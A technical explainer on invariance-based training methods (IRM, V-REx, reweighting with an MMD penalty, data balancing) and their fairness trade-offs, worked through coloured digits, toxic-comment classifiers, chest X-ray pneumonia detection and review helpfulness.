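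This is the same for both values of $\sigma^2$ only if the square bracket is zero, which requires $a_2=1$ and $a_1=0$. So the only linear model with equal risk uses the effect, $X_2$, as its prediction of $Y$ and gives no weight to the cause, $X_1$. In a new environment where $X_2$ no longer depends on $Y$, this model's error could be arbitrarily large. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine an environment that fixes $X_2$ at a million, which would make the squared error about a trillion but would not affect the model that predicts $Y$ from $X_1$.

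*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges that V-REx performed poorly on tasks of this type, because it does not distinguish high risk caused by a poor fit from high risk caused by noisy labels. V-REx did better than IRM when the mix of inputs also changed between environments, as in versions of the coloured digits that varied the mix of digits or shades as well as the link between colour and label.

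### Scores on the coloured digits

The original coloured digits have equal label noise in every environment, so both methods should learn to use shape. They mostly did:

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Minimising the worst training risk | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
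| Plain training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

The difference between V-REx and IRM is too small to matter, since IRM's test accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.5 points over ten runs. Predicting the label from colour is right 85% of the time on average in the training environments, and no rule can do better on fresh images from them. Plain training scored above 85% in those environments, so the network must have memorised some of the random label flips.

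Both methods achieved these scores with settings, including the weight on the penalty, that were tuned on the test environment, which a real team would not have. A team that tuned on held-out images from the training environments would see 85% accuracy for colour and 75% for shape, and would choose a small penalty. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* also reports results from DomainBed, a benchmark suite that allows tuning on held-out training images. There, plain training scored 52.0% on coloured digits, IRM 51.8% and V-REx 52.1%. These figures are not comparable with those in the table because DomainBed averages over different choices of test environment. On three other image datasets, neither method beat plain training by more than 0.7 points.

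*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) showed that IRM itself can fail badly when the test data are not similar enough to the training data, even though it was designed for that situation. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) examined the penalty used in practice, which checks only whether rescaling the model's output would help. It found that the penalty can miss the right invariance even in problems very similar to the coloured digits, and that the resulting model can generalise worse than one from plain training.

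### Toxic comments

Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, used IRM, rather than V-REx, to test whether a method from this line of work could make a classifier fairer. Their data were comments on online news articles, which human annotators had labelled for toxicity and for whether they were about particular demographic groups. About 28% of the comments about Black people were labelled toxic, compared with 11% of all comments. A classifier can therefore lower its error rate by treating any mention of Black people as a sign of toxicity, but it will then wrongly flag harmless comments about them.

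They ran a separate experiment for each of four identities: Black, Muslim, LGBTQ and neurodiverse. Every environment contained comments about the identity and comments not about it, and half of all comments in each environment were toxic. The environments differed only in how often identity and toxicity matched, which, as with the digits, was in 80% and 90% of the comments in the training environments and 10% at test. The classifiers were logistic regressions on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a comment's meaning.

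Adragna and colleagues measured fairness by two gaps between comments about the identity and other comments. The equalized-odds gap is the average of the differences in false positive rate and false negative rate. The demographic-parity gap is the difference in the share of comments flagged. The table gives the accuracies and equalized-odds gaps, with plain training first and IRM second.

| Identity | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment | Equalized-odds gap at test |
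|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3% / 80.6% | 48.2% / 58.1% | 49.6 / 29.8 points |
| Muslim | 84.7% / 81.1% | 48.6% / 57.0% | 48.8 / 32.5 points |
| LGBTQ | 84.4% / 78.7% | 55.7% / 60.5% | 38.2 / 23.6 points |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0% / 80.3% | 63.0% / 62.5% | 26.9 / 25.0 points |

IRM improved both test accuracy and equalized odds for three of the four identities and made little difference for the fourth. Adragna and colleagues take this to suggest that robustness and fairness can go together, but in their design the two are almost the same measurement. The share of comments in which identity and toxicity match falls from an average of 85% in training to 10% at test, a drop of 75 points. If a model wrongly flags comments about the identity more often than other comments, and misses toxic comments more often when they are not about the identity, the decomposition of risk by label and group implies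 that its accuracy falls by 0.75 times its equalized-odds gap. For the Black identity, this predicts falls of 37.2 points for plain training and 22.4 for IRM, and the actual falls were 37.1 and 22.5. The prediction is within one point for all eight models in the table.

The demographic-parity gap fell from 10.3 to 2.4 points for the Black identity and rose from 2.3 to 4.3 for LGBTQ, but it is a poor measure here. In the test environment, only 10% of the comments about the identity are toxic, compared with 90% of the others, so a perfect classifier would have a gap of 80 points.

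Even with IRM, the classifiers were far from risk-invariant. Adragna and colleagues estimate that a model that ignored identity completely could reach about 80% accuracy at test. IRM reached between 57% and 63%, with settings tuned partly on the test environment, as in the digit experiments. When they gave the classifiers an explicit indicator of whether a comment was about the identity, test accuracy fell by about 12 points on average for plain training and by about 3 for IRM. This supports their explanation that IRM relied less on identity than plain training did, though IRM still used it somewhat.

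Adragna and colleagues then looked for the stable feature that IRM was using, and the best candidate was comment length. They represented each comment by either the sum or the average of its word embeddings. The sum tends to be larger for longer comments, while averaging removes this information. IRM's test accuracy was 62.3% with sums and 50.0%, exactly chance, with averages.

Length does not make a comment toxic, but it counted as a stable feature because its relation to toxicity stayed the same while the researchers varied the role of identity. That relation would probably be different on a site such as Twitter, which tightly limits the length of posts. A penalty on differences between environments can only remove a shortcut whose strength varies between them.

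### When equal risk singles out the causes

Both methods were developed in the hope that a model that performs equally well in every environment would rely on the causes of the label. In most of this work, environments change some of the inputs but not how the causes produce the label, so the causes remain a reliable basis for prediction. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proves a version of this claim for linear models under squared error. If, for each input, there are three environments that fix it at three different values, then only the model with the true causal coefficients has equal risk in all the environments. For any other model, equal risk would require all three values of some input to solve the same quadratic equation, which has at most two solutions.

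The theorem assumes that the label is equally noisy everywhere, which rules out the example with variances of 10 and 20. It also assumes that the inputs include all of the label's causes.

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, reached equal risk differently. They treat environments as random draws and minimise the level that a model's risk stays below with probability $\alpha$, for example in 90% of environments. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, their algorithm learns a model with equal risk across environments, and they give conditions under which this is the causal model. A smaller $\alpha$ suits a team that doesn't want to give up much accuracy to guard against very unlikely environments.

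In *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) link equal risk for the causal model to linear systems with *additive shifts*, in which an environment adds something to the inputs but does not directly change the label. The causal model's only error is then the label's noise, which has the same variance in every environment. Outside this case, the causal model may not have equal risk.

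Berarducci and colleagues' own method therefore doesn't require equal risk. It uses two environments and looks for coefficients at which any small change would alter both risks by the same amount. It minimises the average risk plus a penalty, with weight $\gamma$, for distance from those coefficients. They prove that this penalised risk equals the model's worst-case risk over a set of unseen populations, and that the set grows with $\gamma$. V-REx's weight $\beta$ has no such direct interpretation.

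The most stable model can differ from the causal one. In one simulation, $X_1$ is a cause of the label and $X_2$ is an effect of it, and the second environment shifts the label directly. The true causal coefficients are 1 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$, but the method tends towards 0.44 and −0.92. $X_2$ is useful because it reflects the shift in the label, which $X_1$ does not.

Their results on real data were mixed. They predicted the activity of one gene from nine others in human retinal cells, and tested the models on 417 interventions not in the training data. When they trained on all 12,605 cells, ordinary least squares had the lower error for about 75% of the interventions. With only 100 cells from each environment, their method had the lower error for about 77%.

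Even in linear systems with additive shifts, the environments have to differ enough. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) finds that large shifts separate candidate models into those whose risk stays the same and those whose risk becomes large. Without knowing the causal structure and which variables shifted, many models may have invariant risk, and the guarantees are weaker. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) notes that interventions on the causes themselves are needed to distinguish the full set of causes from only some of them.

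### Keeping only part of the model fixed

All of these methods look for one model to use unchanged in every environment. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) instead lets part of the model adapt. It expresses the probability of each label given the inputs as a fixed function of the inputs and a second quantity that varies between environments. The method learns the fixed function from the training environments and can estimate the second quantity in a new environment from unlabelled inputs.

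The clinic from the last section could use this idea, since its lesion appears in 80% of diseased patients and 20% of healthy ones at any age and in any town. Suppose the clinic opens a branch in a new town and finds lesions in 74% of the older patients. If a share $q$ of them have the disease, then $0.8q+0.2(1-q)=0.74$, so $q=0.9$. The clinic now knows how closely age and disease go together in this town without having diagnosed anyone there, and it can weigh age and the lesion accordingly.

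Goddard and Xiang report that their method did better than the invariance-based methods they compared it with, on both simulated data and data from a physical optical testbed. The method needs a batch of unlabelled cases from the new environment, and at least one effect of the label must keep a stable relation to the label.

A model that adapts this way is not risk-invariant. With enough patients to estimate the lesion rates well, the clinic could reach the lowest possible error rate in each town. That rate is 10% where $m=0.9$ and never above the sign model's 20%.

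## Pneumonia on chest X-rays: ignoring the patient's sex

V-REx and IRM find unstable clues by comparing populations, so they need training data from several. A hospital often has data from only one population, but it may already suspect which clue is unstable and have its value recorded for every training image. Makar and colleagues developed a training method for this situation, and Makar and D'Amour worked out what the method means for fairness. Both papers use the example of a network that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays and might use the patient's sex as a shortcut.

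### How disease and sex shape the image

Let $y$ be 1 for patients with pneumonia and 0 for healthy ones, and let $z$ be 1 for women and 0 for men. In the causal picture behind both papers, the disease and the patient's sex both affect the X-ray $x$. The two are correlated in the data, but neither causes the other. The correlation comes from something else, such as the place where the data were collected. The disease affects the image only through certain features $x^*$, for example cloudy patches in the lungs. It must be possible to compute these features from the image, but the team doesn't need to know how. The joint distribution is then

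$$P(x,y,z)=P(y)\,P(z\mid y)\,P(x^*\mid y)\,P(x\mid x^*,z).$$

The factor $P(x^*\mid y)$ does not contain $z$, which means pneumonia produces the same kinds of patches in women and men. The last factor covers the rest of the image, which depends on sex. The family consists of all populations that share these factors except $P(z\mid y)$, which can take any value. Changes in $P(z\mid y)$ are the correlation shifts of the earlier sections.

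Makar and D'Amour consider this account plausible for pneumonia, because the disease causes the abnormalities on the X-ray and looks much the same in both sexes. They also assume that the training data contain all four combinations of sex and disease. If a hospital had never X-rayed a man with pneumonia, no one could use its data to measure how well a model performs on such men.

A network can easily tell men from women on a chest X-ray. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, predicted sex from the internal features of general-purpose image models with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

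### What follows from the causal picture

Separation makes the conditional risks $R(0,y)$ and $R(1,y)$ equal for each label, which is the condition for equal risk under every correlation shift. A model that satisfies separation in the training data is therefore risk-invariant over the whole family. The result requires only that the distribution of images within each combination of sex and disease stay the same, and it does not depend on $x^*$.

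The other results do depend on $x^*$. Consider the balanced distribution, where sex and disease are independent. By Bayes' rule, the probability of disease given the image satisfies

$$P^\circ(y\mid x)\;\propto\;P(y)\,P(x^*\mid y)\sum_z P(z)\,P(x\mid x^*,z).$$

The sum does not contain $y$, so it cancels when we scale the probabilities for $y=0$ and $y=1$ to add up to one. The result depends on the image only through $x^*$. Under log loss, the best model on the balanced distribution is therefore $f^*(x)=P(y=1\mid x^*)$, which uses only the disease features.

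Because $x^*$ is independent of sex given the disease, this model satisfies separation and is therefore risk-invariant. It is also optimal on one member of the family, so it is both the optimal risk-invariant predictor and minimax-optimal.

But $f^*$ violates independence whenever sex and disease are correlated, as the clinic's lesion model did, because the group with more disease gets higher predictions on average as long as $x^*$ is informative. In the training data that Makar and D'Amour constructed, 30% of patients had pneumonia, 90% of the patients with pneumonia were women, and 90% of the healthy patients were men, so about 79% of the women and 5% of the men had pneumonia.

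Independence requires a model to flag the same share $r$ of women and men, so its error rate in each sex is at least the distance between $r$ and the prevalence in that sex. The two error rates therefore add up to at least the difference in prevalence, a bound that Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) use in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* In this population the difference is 75 points, so independence would force an error rate of at least 37% in at least one sex.

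Independence is also hard to preserve when prevalences change. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* proves that a useful classifier can satisfy it under two different sets of prevalences only if the changes in the two groups' prevalences have a particular ratio, which depends on the classifier's error rates.

### The price in the training population

In the training population, the formula for the probability of disease has $P(z\mid y)$ in the sum instead of $P(z)$, so the sum no longer cancels. Anything in the image that indicates sex then becomes evidence about the disease. The model with the lowest risk on the training distribution therefore generally uses this evidence and violates separation.

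For example, suppose the only disease feature is a cloudy patch, which appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of healthy patients. With the training data just described, the models would give these probabilities of pneumonia:

| | Woman, patch | Woman, no patch | Man, patch | Man, no patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model on the training distribution | 94% | 49% | 16% | 1% |
| Optimal risk-invariant model | 63% | 10% | 63% | 10% |

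The model that performs best in the training population assigns a woman with clear lungs three times the probability of pneumonia that it assigns a man with a visible patch. If the hospital flags everyone whose predicted probability is above 50%, it flags only women with a patch and misses every man with pneumonia. Even so, the model's error rate in the training population is 10%, compared with 20% for the invariant model.

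If the correlation reversed, so that 90% of the patients with pneumonia were men and 90% of the healthy patients were women, the model that uses sex would have an error rate of 40%, while the invariant model's would still be 20%. The two models have equal error rates when sex matches the label in about 63% of cases.

Makar and D'Amour conclude that whether fairness conflicts with performance depends on the populations in which a team measures performance. A team that cares only about the training population has no performance reason to impose separation. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) similarly prove limits on what methods that remove group information can achieve when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

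### Training with weights and a penalty

The proof suggests a training method: imitate the balanced distribution and find the best model there. Makar and colleagues start by giving each training image the weight

$$u(y,z)=\frac{P(y)\,P(z)}{P(y,z)}.$$

This is how common the combination of sex and disease would be if the two were independent, divided by how common it is in the data. With the numbers above, a man with pneumonia gets a weight of 6.6 and a woman with pneumonia 0.38. A healthy woman gets 3.4 and a healthy man 0.73. After weighting, women make up 34% of both the sick and the healthy. The average weighted loss in the training data is

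$$\sum_{y,z}P(y,z)\,u(y,z)\,R(z,y)=\sum_{y,z}P(y)\,P(z)\,R(z,y),$$

which is the risk on the balanced distribution.

Weighting alone would be enough with unlimited data, but with limited data it makes the results noisy, because a few men with pneumonia have a large influence. By the usual formula, weights this uneven reduce the effective sample size to about 40% of the actual size.

The other part of the method is a penalty that reduces this noise. The network first turns an image into a representation $\phi(x)$, a list of numbers, and then turns the representation into a prediction. On the balanced distribution, $x^*$ is independent of sex, so a representation that contains only the disease features has the same distribution for women and men. The penalty measures how far a representation departs from this, using the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). This is the largest difference between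 women's and men's averages that any function in a chosen class can produce. For the class used here, its square can be computed from similarities between pairs of images:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\text{(average similarity of two women)}+\text{(average similarity of two men)}-2\,\text{(average similarity of a woman and a man)}.$$

The similarity of two representations is near 1 when they are close together and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If women's and men's representations have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. If they form separate clusters, representations are more similar within each sex than between the sexes, and the MMD is positive. The averages use the weights $u$, so they describe the balanced distribution rather than the training data. Training minimises the weighted loss plus a penalty of $\alpha$ times the squared MMD.

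Makar and colleagues prove that if the MMD is at most $\tau$, the risk on any member of the family exceeds the risk on the balanced distribution by at most $2\tau$. The proof assumes that the representation determines the label, which is a strong condition. For a linear model, they also show that the penalty helps with limited data by restricting how strongly the prediction can respond to the direction that separates the average woman's image from the average man's.

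Let $B_z$ be the largest size of an image's component along that direction, $B_r$ the largest size of the rest, and $A$ the limit on the model's coefficients. A standard upper bound on how much a model can overfit $n$ images is proportional to $A\sqrt{B_r^2+B_z^2}/\sqrt n$ without the penalty and to $AB_r/\sqrt n$ when the penalty forces the MMD to zero. If sex accounts for much of the variation between images, the second bound is much smaller. Makar and colleagues call this reduction a "free lunch" because the best model on the balanced distribution already satisfies the constraint. Both expressions are upper bounds, so the smaller one suggests that the penalty reduces overfitting but doesn't guarantee it.

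The weights are essential to the penalty too. In the unweighted data, most of the women are ill and most of the men are healthy, so even a representation of only the disease features has a different distribution for each sex. An unweighted penalty would push the network to remove that difference, either by discarding information about the disease or by using sex to offset the difference. This would enforce independence between the representation and sex in the training population, with all the drawbacks described above.

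### Why not impose separation directly?

A more direct method compares women with men separately among the sick and among the healthy, and adds the two MMDs. This conditional penalty imposes separation without weights. But networks learn from small batches of images, and the penalty splits each batch by label before comparing the sexes. In Makar and colleagues' example, a batch has 16 images and 10% of the labels are positive, so the network would have to estimate the difference between the groups among positives from about two images.

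Makar and D'Amour used batches of 64. With their training data, a batch contains about 19 patients with pneumonia, of whom about two are men. If the batches are random, around one in seven contains no men with pneumonia, so the conditional penalty can't compare sick men with sick women. The weighted penalty doesn't split the batch by label, so it can still compare all the women with all the men. But it also depends on the few men with pneumonia, who each have a weight of 6.6, and Makar and D'Amour warn that very uneven weights can make it unstable too. They suggest computing the conditional penalty on both training and validation data. If the two values differ a lot, the weighted penalty may be the better choice.

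Kina and Petersen (2026) had the same problem in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* with a simpler penalty, which applies to differences in the average score within each label. One of their solutions is to store the latest score of every training image, so that each average comes from the full dataset instead of one batch.

To choose the settings, Makar and colleagues first discard every model whose MMD on five parts of the validation data differs significantly from zero, and then pick the best-performing model that remains. This needs no data from the test population, unlike the tuning on the coloured digits. However, the significance test uses only five numbers, so it can miss moderate differences.

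### Results on chest X-rays

Both papers used CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. Makar and D'Amour kept the 21,232 studies clearly labeled as either pneumonia or no findings. They left out patients with other lung conditions, some of which look like pneumonia, so the task is easier than a radiologist's. Both papers created a correlation between sex and disease by removing healthy women from the training data.

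In the 2021 experiment, 90% of the women in the training data had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. Makar and colleagues tested each model on new patients from the same distribution and on a shifted population in which half of each sex had pneumonia. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Training method | AUROC, shifted | AUROC, same distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and penalty | 0.75 | 0.85 |
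| Weights only | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Unweighted penalty | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Plain network | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| V-REx | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Combining the weights with the penalty gave the best performance under the shift and nearly the best without it. The model was still far from invariant, with an AUROC 0.10 lower under the shift. Separation fixes the distribution of scores within each label, so a model that satisfied it would have the same AUROC in both populations. AUROC fell by only 0.03 with V-REx and 0.02 with the conditional penalty, but both did worse than the combination in each population, so a hospital that chose the model with the most equal performance would have ended up with a worse one.

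Makar and colleagues attribute V-REx's poor results to its lack of weights and to the need to split the data into four groups. If the groups are the four combinations of sex and label, V-REx also penalises any difference in risk between the sick and the healthy. Invariance under correlation shifts doesn't require those risks to be equal.

The plain network's result on the training distribution is suspiciously low. In the training data, women made up 75% of the patients with pneumonia and less than 4% of the healthy ones. A classifier that used only each patient's sex would have an AUROC of about 0.86, but the plain network reached just 0.71. Its results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard error of 0.06. So this experiment doesn't show that a model can avoid the shortcut without losing performance on the training distribution, because the plain network had not learned to use the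 shortcut well.

The 2022 experiment shows more clearly what a model loses by ignoring the patient's sex. Makar and D'Amour trained each network for 50 passes through the data instead of 10, which may be why the plain network did better. They defined the skew slightly differently, as the share of patients with pneumonia who are women and the share of healthy patients who are men. Both shares were 90% in training and 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95% in the six test populations, always with the same overall frequency of pneumonia. The AUROC of a model that used only the patient's sex would equal the share, so it would be 0.9 on the training distribution and 0.1 in the 10% population, where the correlation is reversed.

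This time the plain network was the best model on the training distribution, as the theory predicts, but it deteriorated quickly as the correlation weakened and reversed. The network with weights and penalty was worse than the plain network on the training distribution but did best on the populations least like the training distribution. The conditional penalty left some dependence on sex. The unweighted penalty led to the opposite dependence, because most of the women in the training population were ill and the network had to lower women's scores and raise men's to make them similar.

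Makar and D'Amour also measured risk invariance directly, as the gap between a model's highest and lowest log loss over the six populations. Models with smaller gaps came closer to equalized odds. Independence did not follow this pattern, since the unweighted penalty came closer to it than the weighted one but gave a less invariant model. The weighted penalty even came closer to equalized odds than the conditional penalty, which is designed to enforce equalized odds directly.

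The test populations were resampled from the same collection of images, so the images within each combination of sex and disease had the same distribution in every test population. The experiments therefore show that the training method works when the family is right, but they don't show that two real hospitals differ only in the ways the family allows.

Makar and colleagues found a similar pattern on images of water birds and land birds pasted onto water and land backgrounds, where the background is the shortcut. With a 90% correlation in training, combining the weights and the penalty gave the most robust model. The penalty also helped when the training data were balanced, but this advantage disappeared when the backgrounds were harder to tell apart.

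### How much does the penalty add?

In a more recent experiment on CheXpert, Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. Sex matched the label in 95% of the training images. They tested the networks on one population where sex and the label were uncorrelated and another where the correlation was reversed. The results suggest that simple rebalancing can provide most of the improvement on such populations.

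| Training method | AUROC, no correlation | AUROC, reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| MMD penalty | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Rebalancing and MMD penalty | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Rebalancing and distance-correlation penalty | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Rebalancing here means showing the network the rare combinations of sex and disease more often, which has the same aim as the weights. It raised the AUROC on the reversed population from below chance to 0.84, and the best penalty added only 0.01. The MMD penalty made the rebalanced network worse. Müller and Berens apply the MMD differently from Makar and colleagues, so this result doesn't refute the original method. They split the representation into a part for the disease and a part for sex and penalise differences between the two parts, whereas the original method compares the representations of women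 and men. In the 2021 experiment, using the penalty along with the weights raised the AUROC under the shift from 0.69 to 0.75, so the penalty's benefit seems to vary with the task and the details of training.

### Probabilities that are wrong for both sexes

Separation has another drawback, which the AUROC doesn't measure. In the example of the cloudy patch, the optimal risk-invariant model gives everyone with a patch a 63% probability of pneumonia. In the training population, the true probability is 94% for women with a patch and 16% for men with one, so a doctor who took the 63% literally would undertreat women and overtreat men. The model's probabilities are correct for both sexes only where pneumonia is equally common in both.

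Parikh and colleagues measured this effect on CheXpert after removing half of the women with the disease. They compared plain training with a method that makes the representation independent of sex within each label, which implies separation. For oedema, or fluid in the lungs, the equalized-odds gap fell from 0.10 to 0.02 and the AUROC only from 0.84 to 0.83. But they also measured how far the average predicted probability was from the actual frequency of the disease in each sex. The difference between the sexes grew from 1 point to 7 for oedema, and from 1 point to 5 for an enlarged heart. Sex could still be partly predicted from the representations, so exact separation might have done more harm.

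This problem is simple to solve if the hospital knows each patient's sex when it uses the model. Kina and Petersen observe that ordinary training fits each group's probabilities to how common the disease is in that group's training data, so they correct the probabilities afterwards, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. In the patch example, the correction multiplies men's odds of pneumonia by nine and divides women's by nine. The predicted probability rises from 16% to 63% for a man with a patch and falls from 49% to 10% for a woman without one. After the correction, the model that used sex the most makes exactly the same predictions as the optimal risk-invariant model, which ignores sex. The same formula can then adjust the probabilities to the actual prevalences in a new hospital, if they are known.

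Kina and Petersen tested their correction on a different shortcut. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest drain to treat it, and networks learn to look for the drain instead of signs of the disease. The correction raised a plain network's AUROC from 0.23 to 0.73 on cases where the drain was misleading, but lowered it from nearly 1 to 0.73 on cases where the drain pointed to the right answer. The test sets had only 100 images, but the result suggests that the network had learned the real signs of the disease and gave more weight to the drain. The method of Makar and colleagues remains useful when the group is recorded for the training images but unknown for new patients.

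### When the disease looks different in different groups

The result about the optimal risk-invariant predictor requires the disease features to have the same distribution, given the label, in both groups. Indirect evidence suggests that, for some chest conditions, a model can at least ignore sex without losing much information about the disease. Sharma removed the directions that encode age and sex from the features of three image models, then retrained a simple classifier for enlarged heart and pleural effusion. The AUROC fell by between 0.013 and 0.026.

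This could have happened because the classifiers had used age and sex as shortcuts, or because the signs of disease overlapped with the signs of age and sex. Sharma tested this by pairing each sick patient with a healthy one of the same sex and nearly the same age, so that neither attribute could help predict the disease. On these pairs, removing the two directions worsened performance by less than 0.001 more than removing directions built from shuffled ages and sexes did. This suggests the classifiers had used shortcuts, although the test can't reliably detect overlaps that worsen performance by less than 0.005, and it didn't include pneumonia.

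The assumption can also fail because one group is sicker. If women with a disease tended to reach the hospital at a later stage than men, their X-rays would differ even if the disease developed identically in both sexes. Parikh and colleagues point out that requiring separation would then hide a real difference. The model would have to give women and men with the disease the same distribution of scores, so the same score would mean more severe disease in a woman than in a man.

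The assumption clearly fails for the electrocardiograms that Makar and D'Amour mention, where the signs of a heart condition depend on the patient's age. Separation would still imply risk invariance in this case. But the best model on the balanced distribution may no longer satisfy separation, so requiring invariance can rule out the best model even on that distribution.

For example, suppose 30% of patients have a heart condition whose only sign, visible on an electrocardiogram, appears in 90% of adults with the condition, 60% of children with it and 10% of healthy patients of any age. The best model on the balanced distribution predicts the condition whenever the sign is present. Its error rate is 10% if all of the sick patients are adults and 19% if they are all children. No model can do better for the children, so a risk-invariant model would have to misclassify sick adults it could have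 diagnosed, until it missed 40% of them too. Its error rate would then be 19% in every population. This is levelling down, because missing more diagnoses among adults does not help the children.

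## Digits, product reviews and celebrity photos: training on balanced data

On chest X-rays, the best model on the balanced distribution is risk-invariant because the disease and the patient's sex leave separate marks on the image. The electrocardiogram example showed that this can fail when the marks aren't separate. Schrouff and colleagues worked out more general conditions for risk invariance and tested balancing on four causal structures. Balancing is a popular remedy that changes only the training data, and in some comparisons it has performed as well as more complicated methods.

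### What balancing changes

*Joint balancing* makes the label and the group independent in the training data. A team can weight each case by $P(y)P(z)/P(y,z)$, as in the pneumonia experiments, or sample cases in proportion to those weights. If there are only a few combinations of label and group, it can also discard cases from the common combinations or repeat cases from the rare ones until all combinations are the same size. These methods all preserve $P(x\mid y,z)$, the distribution of inputs within each combination.

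Balancing only the labels can still leave a model with a shortcut. Suppose a quarter of a hospital's patients have a disease, and women make up 80% of the sick and 40% of the healthy, so half of all patients are women. The hospital then resamples its data so that half of the patients in it are sick. The share of women within each group stays the same, so a model can still use sex as a shortcut. The data are also less balanced by sex than before, because 60% of the patients in it are now women. Schrouff and colleagues derive the condition under which balancing the labels makes another attribute less balanced.

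### Two conditions

In a photograph of a bear, the animal's shape depends on the species (the label), the snow depends on the background (the group), and the colour of the fur may depend on both. Schrouff and colleagues call features like fur colour *entangled*. The sign on the electrocardiogram was also entangled, since it depended on both the heart condition and the patient's age. Let $x^*$ be the part of the input that is causally connected to the label but not to the group.

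The best model on the balanced distribution $P^\circ$ is risk-invariant under every correlation shift if two conditions hold:

$$P^\circ(y\mid x)=P^\circ(y\mid x^*)\qquad\text{and}\qquad P^\circ(x^*\mid y,z)=P^\circ(x^*\mid y).$$

The first condition means that, in the balanced data, the rest of the input adds no information about the label once $x^*$ is known. The second means that $x^*$ has the same distribution in both groups among cases with the same label.

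The reasoning is the same as for the X-rays. Under squared loss or log loss, the first condition implies that the best model on the balanced data uses only $x^*$. By the second condition, this model satisfies separation, so it is risk-invariant. It is also minimax-optimal, though not necessarily the best model on each population.

Balancing does not guarantee either condition, since it only makes $y$ and $z$ independent. Schrouff and colleagues give a version of the conditions that a team can check on the original data if it observes all the features separately, as in a spreadsheet. The rest of the input must be independent of $x^*$ and the label given the group, and $x^*$ must be independent of the group given the label. Both versions are sufficient but not necessary. The network also has to come close to the best model on the balanced data, which better data alone can't ensure.

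The second condition is demanding. Pfohl and colleagues analysed which fairness criteria follow from various causal graphs. Separation follows from only one graph, in which the groups differ only in how common the label is, and only for models that don't take the group as an input.

### Digits with coloured noise

In their first experiment, Schrouff and colleagues used images of handwritten digits labelled by whether the digit was below 5, with 98% of the labels correct. They replaced the top of each image with red or blue noise, which was red for 95% of the low digits and 10% of the high ones. The task is anti-causal because the label determines the digit's shape, and colour is linked to shape only through the label, so both conditions hold.

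They trained small networks on 30,000 of these images and on a balanced set of the same size, then tested them on images with no correlation between colour and label. The table gives the results of this experiment and the next three. The equalized-odds gap is the difference between the groups' average predictions within a label, averaged over the two labels.

| Task | Training data | Accuracy, training distribution | Accuracy, no correlation | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized-odds gap |
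|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Unbalanced | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% | 53.9 points |
| Digits | Balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% | 1.8 points |
| Reviews | Only labels balanced | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% | 54.2 points |
| Reviews | Balanced | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% | 6.0 points |
| Digits, second shortcut | Balanced | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% | 9.4 points |
| Digits, entangled colour | Balanced | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 55.4 points |

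The worst group must be a combination of label and colour. The published formula takes the minimum over the colours alone, but if two equally common colours averaged 71.7% accuracy, neither could be as low as 38.0%, because the other would have to exceed 100%.

The unbalanced network lost 22 points of accuracy when the correlation between colour and label disappeared. Decomposing risk by label and group predicts almost the same loss. The share of images whose colour matched the label fell by 42.5 percentage points, from 92.5% in training to 50% in testing. The network was 53.9 points less accurate on images whose colour didn't match, so the predicted loss is 42.5% of 53.9, or 22.9 points.

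The balanced network had nearly the same accuracy in both columns, but this is weak evidence of risk invariance. Both labels and both colours were about equally common, so the balanced training distribution and the test distribution were practically the same. The small equalized-odds gap of 1.8 points is better evidence. By the same calculation, a gap of that size would change the network's accuracy by less than one point on the original, correlated images. Its accuracy there would be about 88%, roughly six points lower than the unbalanced network's.

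That loss is not inherent in the data. A network that recognised every digit would be right 98% of the time in all of these populations. Colour matched the label less often than that, so using colour could not lower such a network's error rate, even on the correlated images. The unbalanced network presumably used colour because it is easier to learn than shape.

### Helpful reviews

In the Amazon reviews task, a model had to predict from the text of a clothing review whether readers had voted it helpful. The task was causal because the text influences the votes. Schrouff and colleagues created two artificial groups by adding one of two suffixes to common words, so that "the" became "thexxxx" or "theyyyy". The suffix had no effect on the votes, but a hidden random variable affected both the suffix and the label, which created a correlation of 0.35 between them.

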